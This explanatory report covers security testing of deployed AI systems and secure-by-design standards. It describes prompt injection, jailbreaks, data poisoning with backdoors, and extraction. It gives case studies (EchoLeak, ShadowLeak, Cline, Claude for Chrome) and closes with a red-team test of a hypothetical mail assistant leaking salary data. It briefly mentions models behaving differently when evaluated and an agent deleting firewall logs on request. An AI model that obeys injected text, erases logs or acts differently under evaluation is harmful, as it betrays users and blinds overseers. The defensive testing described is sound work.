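# Testing the security of AI systems already in use, and whether secure design can be added afterwards

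## How deployed AI systems differ from other software, and how they are attacked

An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools and permissions through which people use it. It is deployed once real users rely on it for at least part of their work. From then on, anyone who can send it text, or leave text where the system will read it, has some means of attacking it. Security testing is the search for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Much of this testing happens late for AI systems, because many were deployed before anyone had worked out what attacks on them would look like. The opposite approach, called secure by design, treats security as a requirement from the first design decision and through the whole life of a product. It is disputed whether a system built without this approach can gain the same protection afterwards, and the answer may differ between parts of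 the system.

The phrase "AI attack" can mean an attack on an AI system or an attack carried out with one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, treats securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI as three separate areas. A criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails is using AI to attack people, without compromising the chatbot. But if a criminal's email makes a company's AI assistant hand over documents, the criminal has attacked an AI system. Security testing of deployed systems deals only with attacks on the systems themselves.

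### The model and the system around it

Most of these systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a mathematical function with billions of numerical parameters learned from text. It takes a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The model does nothing else, and it has no inbox or password of its own.

The software around the model supplies everything else. It provides the system prompt (standing instructions that describe the model's job), fetches documents, and connects the model to other programs, known as tools. When the model chooses and carries out actions through tools, the system is an agent. An agent runs in a loop. The software sends the model text, reads the action the model has chosen, performs it, adds the result to the text and sends it all back.

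How much harm a bad output can do depends largely on the system around the model. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. Testing the model alone therefore measures only part of the risk. Every tool, data source and memory store also gives an attacker another place to start, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

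Responsibility for an AI system is divided between its developer and its system operator. The developer is the organisation that creates or adapts a model or an AI system. The system operator is the organisation that runs an AI system within its own infrastructure or services. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard that sets duties for each role, states that one organisation can be both. The division determines what each organisation can repair. An operator that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it, and the model's developer seldom knows which files and mailboxes the operator has connected to it.

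### An example: the company mail assistant

A hypothetical company gives its staff an email assistant. It rents a language model from an outside developer and writes the surrounding software itself, so it is both the assistant's developer and its system operator. The assistant reads the user's inbox, searches all company documents and can send email. It keeps no record of its tool calls, so nobody can later find out which documents it opened or why it sent a message. The company released the assistant without a threat model, which is an account of who might attack a system, what they would want and how they might get it.

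None of this requires unusual carelessness. Staff wanted answers from any document, so the company let the assistant search all of them, including some that the employee asking could not open. ASD's ACSC and its partners use a similar system, an email assistant with write access to any inbox, to illustrate how organisations grant overly broad permissions at the design stage. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were written to manipulate both AI assistants and the people they serve.

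### Instructions and data in one stream

A hidden instruction in an email can work because of how a language model processes text. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the software joins the system prompt, the request and the emails into a single text, the prompt, and splits it into tokens. It then uses a table to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers the model can calculate with.

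The model looks up every token in the same table, whoever wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) build their analysis on this fact in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. The word "send" gets the same vector in the company's own instructions as in a stranger's email, and the vector has no permanent mark of its origin. In the layers that follow, an operation called attention updates each position with a weighted sum of information from other positions. That sum combines information from trusted and untrusted text, and both go into the calculation that determines what the assistant does next.

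How well could an ideal observer, looking at one such vector, tell which side it came from? If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, Pant and colleagues give the lowest possible error rate as

P(error) = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie. It is 0 when both sources produce the same vectors in the same proportions and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, which is a wide separation, even the ideal observer is wrong 5% of the time. For the vectors straight out of the table some overlap is certain, since instructions and emails share most of their vocabulary. Deeper in the model, where context has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one, so the result for those layers is only as good as the assumption.

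Developers try to mark where text comes from. They wrap each passage in role tags, which label it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give some roles more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined whether these tags determine which role a model internally assigns to text. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages in different tags, so that the tag was the only thing a probe could learn to detect. They then took text that read like a user's request and tagged it as tool output. One model's probe rated this text about 88% user and 9% tool, which suggests that the model relied more on how the text read than on its tag. Attacks also succeeded more often when the probes measured more of this confusion. Across 1,000 attempts to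 make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into an input such as a web form, and the database runs it. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the flaw behind prompt injection as similar, because in both cases data and instructions share a channel. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before any user input arrives. This remedy depends on a formal grammar that lets a parser tell commands from values, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for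 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The disagreement with NIST is smaller than it sounds, because the flaws are alike even though the SQL remedy does not work for prompt injection.

Models read a single stream because of how developers currently build them, and other designs are possible. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two small models, of about 4 and 7 billion parameters, each in an ordinary version and in a version that received the system prompt and the user's input as separate streams. Both versions learned from the same data, with no training on attacks, and the separated versions resisted prompt injection better. This is encouraging for future models, but it does little for a company whose assistant already runs on an ordinary one. Some attacks would also still work against models with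 separate streams. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt an agent's work even when the agent follows no outside instruction, for instance through the values it passes to a tool. A forged invoice with the wrong account number contains no command, but the mail assistant could still copy the number into a message to the finance department.

### The main types of attack

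**Prompt injection** is an attack in which a model treats text as an instruction that its operator or user never gave. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text. It is indirect when the text is in content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or, in David C's example, a CV with a hidden line that gets the candidate approved for interview. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user, who has done nothing unusual and may see nothing wrong. According to NIST's taxonomy, researchers have shown that such attacks can make a system give false summaries, withhold information or stop using some of its functions. A model inside an email client could forward private messages to the attacker, or send the malicious email to everyone in the address book.

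The damage in such cases comes from the system's privileges. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a component that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The invented company's mail assistant can search documents that a stranger cannot, and it reads the stranger's email. That email could instruct the assistant to find the salary list and send it to an outside address. If the model complied, the theft would involve no leaked password and no software malfunction in the usual sense, because the company permits the assistant to take each of those steps.

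**Jailbreaks** are attempts to get a model to produce output that its developer has restricted, such as help with a crime. They overlap with prompt injection, but Natanzi and Tang define a jailbreak by the safety policy it breaks and an injection by the attacker's text that the model treats as an instruction. Jailbreaking a chatbot without tools produces only restricted text, while a jailbroken agent can also run restricted commands.

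**Data poisoning** happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the data from which a model learns. This may reduce the model's general quality or create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted through later safety training, so anyone who adapts a model of uncertain origin may inherit one. Most documented real cases involve systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016, less than 24 hours after users began to shape its behaviour. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. An attacker can also poison the documents that a system searches, without touching the model. This is the likelier route for the mail assistant, since one misleading file in a shared folder is enough.

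**Extraction** attacks take information out of a system. Attackers may target the training data, parts of which models memorise; NIST reports that some models have revealed email addresses at rates above 8%. They may also target the system prompt, which researchers recovered in more than 60% of cases for certain models and datasets using a small fixed set of queries. Others target the model itself, and outsiders have worked out models' internal dimensions and even some parameters from their answers. In the mail assistant, the company's own documents are probably the most valuable target.

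**Compromised third-party tools** let an attacker act from inside the system. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The mail assistant would face the same danger if its document search came from an outside supplier, and investigators would have no logs to examine.

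### Why testing is hard after release

A tester of conventional software can usually repeat a test and expect the same result. A language model produces a probability distribution over possible outputs, and the software commonly draws one of them at random, so the same malicious email may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If an injection works on 2% of attempts, a single trial will miss it 98% of the time. An attacker who sends it to a hundred employees has about an 87% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. One passed test is therefore weak evidence of security, and the operator has to estimate how often an attack succeeds.

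The system under test may also change without any action by the operator, because a developer can replace the model behind an online service or a supplier can alter a tool. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security testing, and to offer previews and numbered versions so that operators can prepare. More generally, NIST notes that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and that new attacks can invalidate its results even if the model does not change. If the company tests its mail assistant in March and the developer replaces the model in May, the March results no longer describe the system in use. Without a record of tool calls, the company would also struggle to notice a change in the assistant's behaviour.

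The range of possible inputs also makes AI systems harder to test. A date field on a web form can reject anything that is not a date, so a tester can divide the possible inputs into a few classes and try each. The mail assistant has to accept any email that anyone sends. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^94 possible 20-token messages, and although nearly all are gibberish, the meaningful ones are still far too many to test one by one. Listing known attacks does not help much either, because, as David C observes, there are endless ways to rephrase one. Pant and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training, where a finite set of examples cannot guarantee that a model will respond alike to every wording of the same content.

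## What secure by design asks of an AI system

Tests cannot cover every email a stranger might send to the mail assistant, so much of its security depends on choices the company made before there was anything to test, such as which documents the assistant could search and whether it could send a message without approval. Secure by design treats security as a requirement in all of these choices, equal to speed or usefulness. A team that cannot make a feature safe enough then has a reason to leave it out.

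Under the principles of CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a maker takes ownership of its customers' security outcomes instead of leaving customers to manage the product's weaknesses. The maker is also transparent and accountable, and it organises the business so that secure design is a top priority. Much of this has little to do with engineering, so a company with excellent programmers would still fall short if nobody responsible for security had the authority to delay a release.

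### Secure by default, defence in depth and patching

A product is secure by default if its initial settings protect a user who changes nothing. The company could have released the mail assistant with sending switched off and let staff turn it on one mailbox at a time. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies extend the idea to failure, advising that an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain. Secure design usually produces good defaults, but a badly designed product can have them too. If the assistant could still search every document in the company, the danger would return as soon as someone switched sending on.

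Defence in depth means using several overlapping controls, so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. The company might screen incoming mail for hidden instructions and also have a person approve outgoing messages. An organisation can add layers like these to almost any system at almost any time. The assistant's designers still have to decide whether it should have access to the salary list at all.

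Secure by design includes patching, which repairs a particular flaw after someone has found it. ETSI requires developers to supply security updates where possible and to have contingency plans for when they can't. Secure by design also means trying to prevent flaws and to limit the damage from those that remain. This matters a great deal for prompt injection, which is possible because a model reads instructions and data in a single stream, and no patch yet removes that cause. The company can still limit what a successful injection could reach.

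### From software principles to a European standard

CISA first wrote its secure-by-design principles for makers of ordinary software. In November 2023 it joined the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in applying them to AI, in the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed. The Guidelines cover all kinds of AI system. They mainly address providers, including those that use someone else's model over the internet, as the company with the mail assistant does.

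The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then proposed a voluntary code based on the Guidelines in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The code gave separate tasks to the different parties in the AI supply chain. After a consultation in the summer of 2024, DSIT published the final version as the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). It added an implementation guide because many respondents had wanted to know how to put the code into practice.

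DSIT took both documents to ETSI, the European standards organisation. In April 2025, ETSI released a technical specification, TS 104 223, which divides 13 core principles into 72 items that an organisation can track (ETSI, 2025). The specification then went through a formal approval procedure in which the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries gathered comments (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). ETSI adopted the result in December 2025 as a full European Standard, EN 304 223.

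The standard's new status did not make it law. ETSI presents it as support for the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act, but a joint committee of two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act.

### The European standard, phase by phase

EN 304 223 covers AI systems meant for deployment, including generative AI, but excludes systems that academics build purely for research. Its five phases run from design to end of life. Developers and system operators have most of the duties, but ETSI also gives some to data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of the data a system uses. In the invented company, the data custodian would be the department that decides who may open which documents. The table below lists the thirteen principles in shortened form.

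| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible | Provisions containing "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats and risks | Operators, developers, data custodians | 4 of 5 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function and performance | Operators, developers | 8 of 9 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 5 of 7 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 of 5 |
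| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 of 7 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 of 6 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 of 6 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 of 6 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 of 6 |
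| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and others affected | Not stated; most duties fall on operators | 4 of 5 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, operators | 2 of 4 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 of 4 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators | 2 of 2 |

The last column matters because ETSI uses "shall" strictly for requirements, which an organisation has to meet before it can claim to conform, and "should" for recommendations, which it may decline. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". Maintenance has the smallest share of provisions with a requirement, at 3 of 8, compared with 18 of 26 in design and 22 of 31 in development.

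### What the main provisions require

**The decision to build.** The earliest duty, in provision 5.1.2-1, applies before a system exists. An organisation deciding whether to create one must carry out a thorough assessment, documenting the problem it wants to solve, the security risks of using AI for it and its strategies for reducing them. For the mail assistant, two pages might have been enough to record that staff wanted quicker answers from company documents, that any stranger could put text in front of the model, and that the model might act on that text. With this written down, the company might have built a search tool that could not send email, or decided against building anything.

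**Permissions.** Under provision 5.1.2-6, an AI system that interacts with other systems or data sources may have only the permissions its function requires, a form of least privilege, and developers and operators must assess the risks of those permissions. How much this restricts the system depends on how narrowly the organisation defines its function. If the company defines the assistant's function as answering any question from any document, the assistant will require access to every document. The written assessment of business need offers some protection against this, because a reviewer can ask whether anyone needed so broad a function. ETSI also recommends that developers verify that they have built in the controls the data custodian specified. A custodian in this company would probably have required the assistant to open only files that the employee asking could open.

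**The origin of training data.** ETSI assumes that developers may fail to keep poisoned data out of training. Public material may contain it, and developers will probably discover it only after training, if at all. Provision 5.2.4-2 therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. The recommended minimum is the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection.

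Suppose researchers report that an attacker altered a popular website during one week in March. A developer that kept records of when it copied each site can check whether it copied this one that week. A developer without them may never find out, because they are hard to reconstruct after training. The records do not prevent poisoning. They also may never reach the companies that rent the model, because ETSI only recommends that developers share their documentation. But an operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and make the documentation available to its users.

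**Testing before release.** Under ETSI's provisions 5.2.5, developers must have every model, application or system tested as part of a security assessment before they release it. Operators must test again before deployment, with the developer's support. This second test is needed because the operator may have connected tools and data that the developer never saw. ETSI's other advice on testing is optional, such as using independent testers with relevant skills and having developers share their findings with operators.

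The standard does not specify how many attempts a test must include or what attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attacker reaches the goal) is acceptable. A short test with poor results could therefore satisfy the testing provisions, although the company would still have to manage the risks the test revealed.

**Major updates.** ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version, and so testing it again (provision 5.4.1-2), but it does not require this or define "major". Other provisions partly make up for this. Developers and operators must address any security risk that arises from a new setting or configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. They must also re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, which arguably includes the new version of a model they already rent. Operators must tell users before updating a model. If the mail assistant's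 model changed in May, the company would therefore have some obligation to check it again, but would largely decide for itself how thoroughly to do so.

**Logging.** Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions so that they can demonstrate compliance, investigate incidents and repair vulnerabilities. The mail assistant fails this provision because it keeps no record of its tool calls. Analysing the logs for anomalies and breaches is only recommended, as is watching for gradual changes in the model's behaviour. An operator could therefore meet the logging requirement without ever reviewing its logs, though investigators could still use them after an incident.

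Developers and operators must also ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks (Provision 5.1.2-2). Taken literally, this seems impossible for any assistant built on an ordinary language model, because nobody knows how to rule out prompt injection.

Other parts of the standard support a milder reading. ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will have a higher level of residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place. Operators may consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they select controls. If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it must inform the operator, who must inform the users. An organisation can therefore run a system with a known weakness if it has managed and disclosed the risk.

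### How an assessor would judge conformance

Words such as "thorough", "withstand" and "major" are open to interpretation. One assessor might accept the company's two-page assessment as thorough, while another might want interviews, diagrams and test results. EN 304 223 contains no method for assessing conformance. ETSI left that to a companion document, TS 104 216, which gives guidance on how to evaluate and validate an AI system against the standard's provisions. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British technology trade association techUK, described the companion as still in development. The standard came into use before its assessment method was ready, and in the meantime a claim to conform depended heavily on who was judging it.

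ETSI (2026) argues in a separate specification, TS 104 008, that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that developers update and retrain. The specification sets out a method for continuous, automated assessment of quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. An assessor using this method would need a steady supply of evidence from the running system, and the mail assistant, without logs, could provide very little.

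### The 2026 guidance on agents

EN 304 223 applies to agents as it does to other AI systems, but has no provisions specific to them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance that ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies issued in May 2026, deals almost entirely with agents built on language models. It is advice and does not define conformance. The agencies treat AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity and say organisations should apply established principles to it. They list secure by design and defence in depth as two separate principles.

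Their most restrictive recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to consider other ways to handle repetitive work before adopting an agent, including dropping tasks of little value. The mail assistant would not meet this standard, because it reads confidential documents and can write to anyone. The company would have to remove or severely restrict one or both of those abilities before the assistant's work could count as low-risk.

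The agencies justify this caution by noting that standards for agents are immature and security tools for them have gaps. Existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly capture real conditions. Some models also behave differently when evaluated. The agencies conclude that organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and should prioritise containment and the ability to undo actions over efficiency gains.

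Organisations already use agents for more than the low-risk uses the guidance advises. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance, it described agents as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments. The guidance partly allows for this by recommending that a human approve high-stakes actions, which an organisation following the low-risk rule to the letter would seldom need. The rule is probably best read as a starting point, and the stricter controls as meant for organisations that go further anyway.

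Many of the controls are more specific than anything in the European standard. In one hypothetical case, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and connects a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its privileges. The system checks permissions only at start-up, so the agent keeps relying on those decisions after an attacker takes over the component. The attacker then gets into account management, followed by billing and refunds. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking identity and authorisation again for each request, and separating agents so that a breach in one does not spread. ETSI's provision on permissions would support both measures but does not specify either.

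In another case, an agent that installs software patches can write to every part of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies would keep agents from writing to logs and hold any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. They also insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. The European standard also requires logging, but a log that the agent can erase would be of little use to an investigator.

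### Testing after release as part of secure design

The six agencies recommend red-teaming both during development and as a regular exercise once an agent is in operation. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail as an attacker would. The agencies also advise operators to monitor an agent's tool calls and internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and to use the findings to repair and strengthen the system. Neither document confines secure by design to the period before release, or reserves red-teaming and monitoring for organisations that were less careful during that period.

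Under their guidance, deployment is also a kind of test. An organisation should give the agent little access and autonomy at first, evaluate it continuously, and expand its role only when the results justify it. If the agent fails, the organisation should remove some of its access. If the company had worked this way, the mail assistant might have spent its first months summarising messages for a few volunteers, unable to send anything.

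ETSI's standard also covers the period after release, though with less emphasis. Besides keeping logs, developers and operators must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and create, test and maintain incident response and recovery plans. An organisation that stopped all security work at release would therefore break several of the standard's requirements, even though the standard's first phase is called secure design.

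Testing a finished system, however well, does not make it secure by design, because some of the duties concern decisions made before the system is built. A red team could show that the mail assistant leaks salary data, and the company could respond by narrowing the assistant's access. But the company could not go back and consider the risks before deciding whether to build the assistant. How far later work can make up for that is a separate question.

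### Evidence of adoption and effect

Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee behind the standard, said in the announcement by ETSI (2026) that organisations "can have full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. The standard itself includes a more cautious warning about remaining risk, and there is no evidence yet to support his stronger claim. No published study measures how many organisations follow EN 304 223 or the May 2026 guidance, or whether those that do suffer fewer successful attacks. The case for both rests on expert judgement and long experience with other software, which is a reasonable basis for advice but does not show how much protection an organisation gains by following it.

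Formal adoption of a standard is easy to document but is little evidence that companies use it. Estonia made the ETSI standard a national one from 31 December 2025, but European standards bodies do this routinely, and it does not show that any Estonian company follows the standard. Growth in the market for AI security services does not show this either. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports that one study counted 66 providers of AI security in the UK in 2025 and another counted 111 in 2026. More firms are selling help, but the figures do not show what their customers do with it.

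The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* comes closest to measuring practice. It found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security measures in place to manage the risks. The 24% may understate how well AI is protected where it is in use, since businesses that are only considering it have nothing to protect yet. Even so, it is low compared with the figures for familiar precautions. In the same survey, 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights, an older application of the idea behind least privilege. The interviews took place between August and December 2025, nearly all of them before the European standard, so the results can serve only as a baseline for judging its effect.

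## Threat intelligence as a source of security tests

ETSI's standard requires the company to test its mail assistant before deployment, but the company has to decide which emails to try. Attacks on similar products are a sensible place to start. Threat intelligence is evidence about who attacks systems, how, and with what results, which defenders collect to act on. For the mail assistant, it might be a researcher's account of a leak in another company's assistant, or a malicious email that another company's staff received.

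The difference between a demonstrated weakness, an attempted attack and a harmful attack is important. A researcher whose email makes an assistant leak a dummy file has demonstrated a weakness. A criminal who sends a similar email to a real company has attempted an attack, even if the assistant ignores it. The attack causes harm if a salary list, or something else of value, reaches someone who should not have it.

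Databases don't always separate possible harm from actual harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to label news articles about AI. An event is a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm and an incident if harm has occurred. In December 2025, many outlets covered OpenAI's admission that its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, may never be fully safe from prompt injection, and several mentioned an agent sending an unwanted resignation email. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* labels one article that mentions the email a hazard, another an incident and a third "complementary information". The number of incidents in such a database therefore depends partly on how journalists worded their articles.

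### Where the reports come from

The most detailed reports usually come from coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the developer about a weakness privately so that the developer can fix it before anyone publishes it. Some developers pay for these reports. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a Google programme that rewards outside researchers and invites some of them to attack features before release.

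A disclosed flaw may then get an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw a number. Many entries have a severity score from 0 to 10. One of the best-known entries for an AI system is CVE-2025-32711, or EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider make the assistant leak company data by sending an email. Microsoft scored it 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In both ratings, the attack required no privileges or user action.

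GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* gives few details about EchoLeak. It classes EchoLeak as an injection flaw, marks it as affecting only a hosted service and links to Microsoft's notice. For ordinary software, a CVE entry helps customers find out whether they need to install an update. Someone testing a different assistant needs to know what the attacker could send and what Copilot could reach, which the record doesn't include.

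Incident databases collect accounts of things that have gone wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) concerns an attack on Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. The entry has a short description, a list of the organisations allegedly involved and links to five reports, two of them from Cline. The editors rely on such reports, so an attack that nobody writes about is unlikely to appear. Large developers and security companies also publish what they see across many customers, which no single operator could observe.

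Two catalogues help testers compare this material. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, which sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how the attacker does it). Each technique has a number, so two teams can tell that they are describing the same technique even if they use different names for it. *AI Memory Poisoning in the Wild*, a demonstration of an attack on assistants that remember things between conversations, uses AML.T0051 for prompt injection and AML.T0080.000 for poisoning an agent's memory.

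The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of the ten main risks for particular kinds of software, including one for applications built on language models and another for agents. Prompt injection comes first in its 2025 list for language models. The categories are broad and overlap. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the Copilot flaw, assigns the stages of that single attack to five OWASP categories. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) places prompt injection under six of the ten categories for agents. A match in OWASP's lists therefore leads a tester to related cases and defences, but it is too general to serve as a test.

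### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, in January 2025 and told Microsoft that month. An attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the assistant could collect internal messages and files and send their contents to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, and The Decoder reported that the full repair took five months by Aim's account. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings afterwards, on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

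EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Copilot, affected a production system, but the only known thefts of data through it were the researchers' own demonstrations. Reddy and Gujral nonetheless call it the first known case of attackers "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from such a system. A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* records that OpenAI learned of it in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

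Repairs do not always come so quickly. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, studied Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that acts for the user on websites. The team found that another extension could start some of Claude's built-in tasks as though the user had asked for them. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, Calendar and latest Google Doc. The attack worked only if the user had a malicious extension with access to Claude's website, and in the default mode the user still had to approve the task. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 with that approval step and 9.6 for users who had switched it off.

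Manifold reported its findings on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed the report because an earlier one covered the underlying problem. The Hacker News (2026) examined the current version of the extension, eight releases later, and found the flaw still there. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July, and the reporters found no CVE entry or public notice and described no victims. The flaw was in the extension, and attackers could exploit it with any of the Claude models the extension offered, so tests of the models alone would have missed it.

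The attack on Cline did reach users. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its public GitHub page, and allowed the agent to run commands. A researcher, Adnan Khan, found that an attacker could take control of the agent through the text of a report, then reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software, because the agent shared storage with the release process. Khan told Cline on 1 January 2026 and got no response until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong credential when it replaced them. On 17 February, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours.

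Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the impact as low. The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without asking, and Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though some may have been to the same machine. The attacker could have used the same access to install harmful software. The attacker may also have started before Khan went public. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes a series of test posts, ending on 31 January, to the suspected attacker. If that is right, someone was already testing the weakness while Khan's private report went unanswered.

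### Turning a report into a test

EchoLeak is the closest of these cases to the company's mail assistant. To make a test from it, the company can start by reducing the report to the attacker's goal, the entry point and the permissions the attack needed. The exact wording of the malicious email matters much less, since the next attacker can write a different one. Reddy and Gujral's account contains enough for a comparison:

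| | Copilot in the EchoLeak research | The mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Internal files and messages | Internal documents, such as the salary list |
| Entry point | An email from outside | An email from outside |
| What the assistant can read | Mail and files the user may open | The user's mail and every company document |
| How data can leave | A web request | An email, and perhaps a web request |
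| What the user has to do | Ask an ordinary question | Ask an ordinary question |

The company then looks for the technique in a catalogue. EchoLeak belongs under prompt injection in both ATLAS and the OWASP list, and other cases filed there, such as ShadowLeak, may suggest more ways for data to leak. The company can also check for duplicates at this stage. Gavish writes that Google's security teams reproduce each new weakness, check whether they already have it, record its technique and impact, and assign it to someone. A small company can easily skip assigning the weakness, because everyone may assume that someone else is dealing with it.

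Next, the company checks whether its own system has the same path from entry point to harm. The table shows that it does, and the assistant is more exposed than Copilot was in two respects. The assistant can open documents that the employee cannot, and it can send email, which Copilot could not do on its own.

The attack path in the Cline case, by contrast, is closed for now because the mail assistant cannot run commands. The company should record that reason and add a simple automatic check that fails if anyone later gives the assistant that ability. The company might also use the Claude for Chrome case to ask something nobody had thought to ask, whether another program on an employee's computer can start the assistant's tasks.

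The company needs a copy of the assistant, a test mailbox and a fake salary list containing a phrase that appears nowhere else. A tester emails the mailbox an instruction to forward the list to an address the company controls, then asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant fails if the phrase reaches that address or leaves by any other route. The tester should also record whether the assistant opened the list. If it opened the list but did not send it, a small change to the model or the software might be enough for the theft to succeed.

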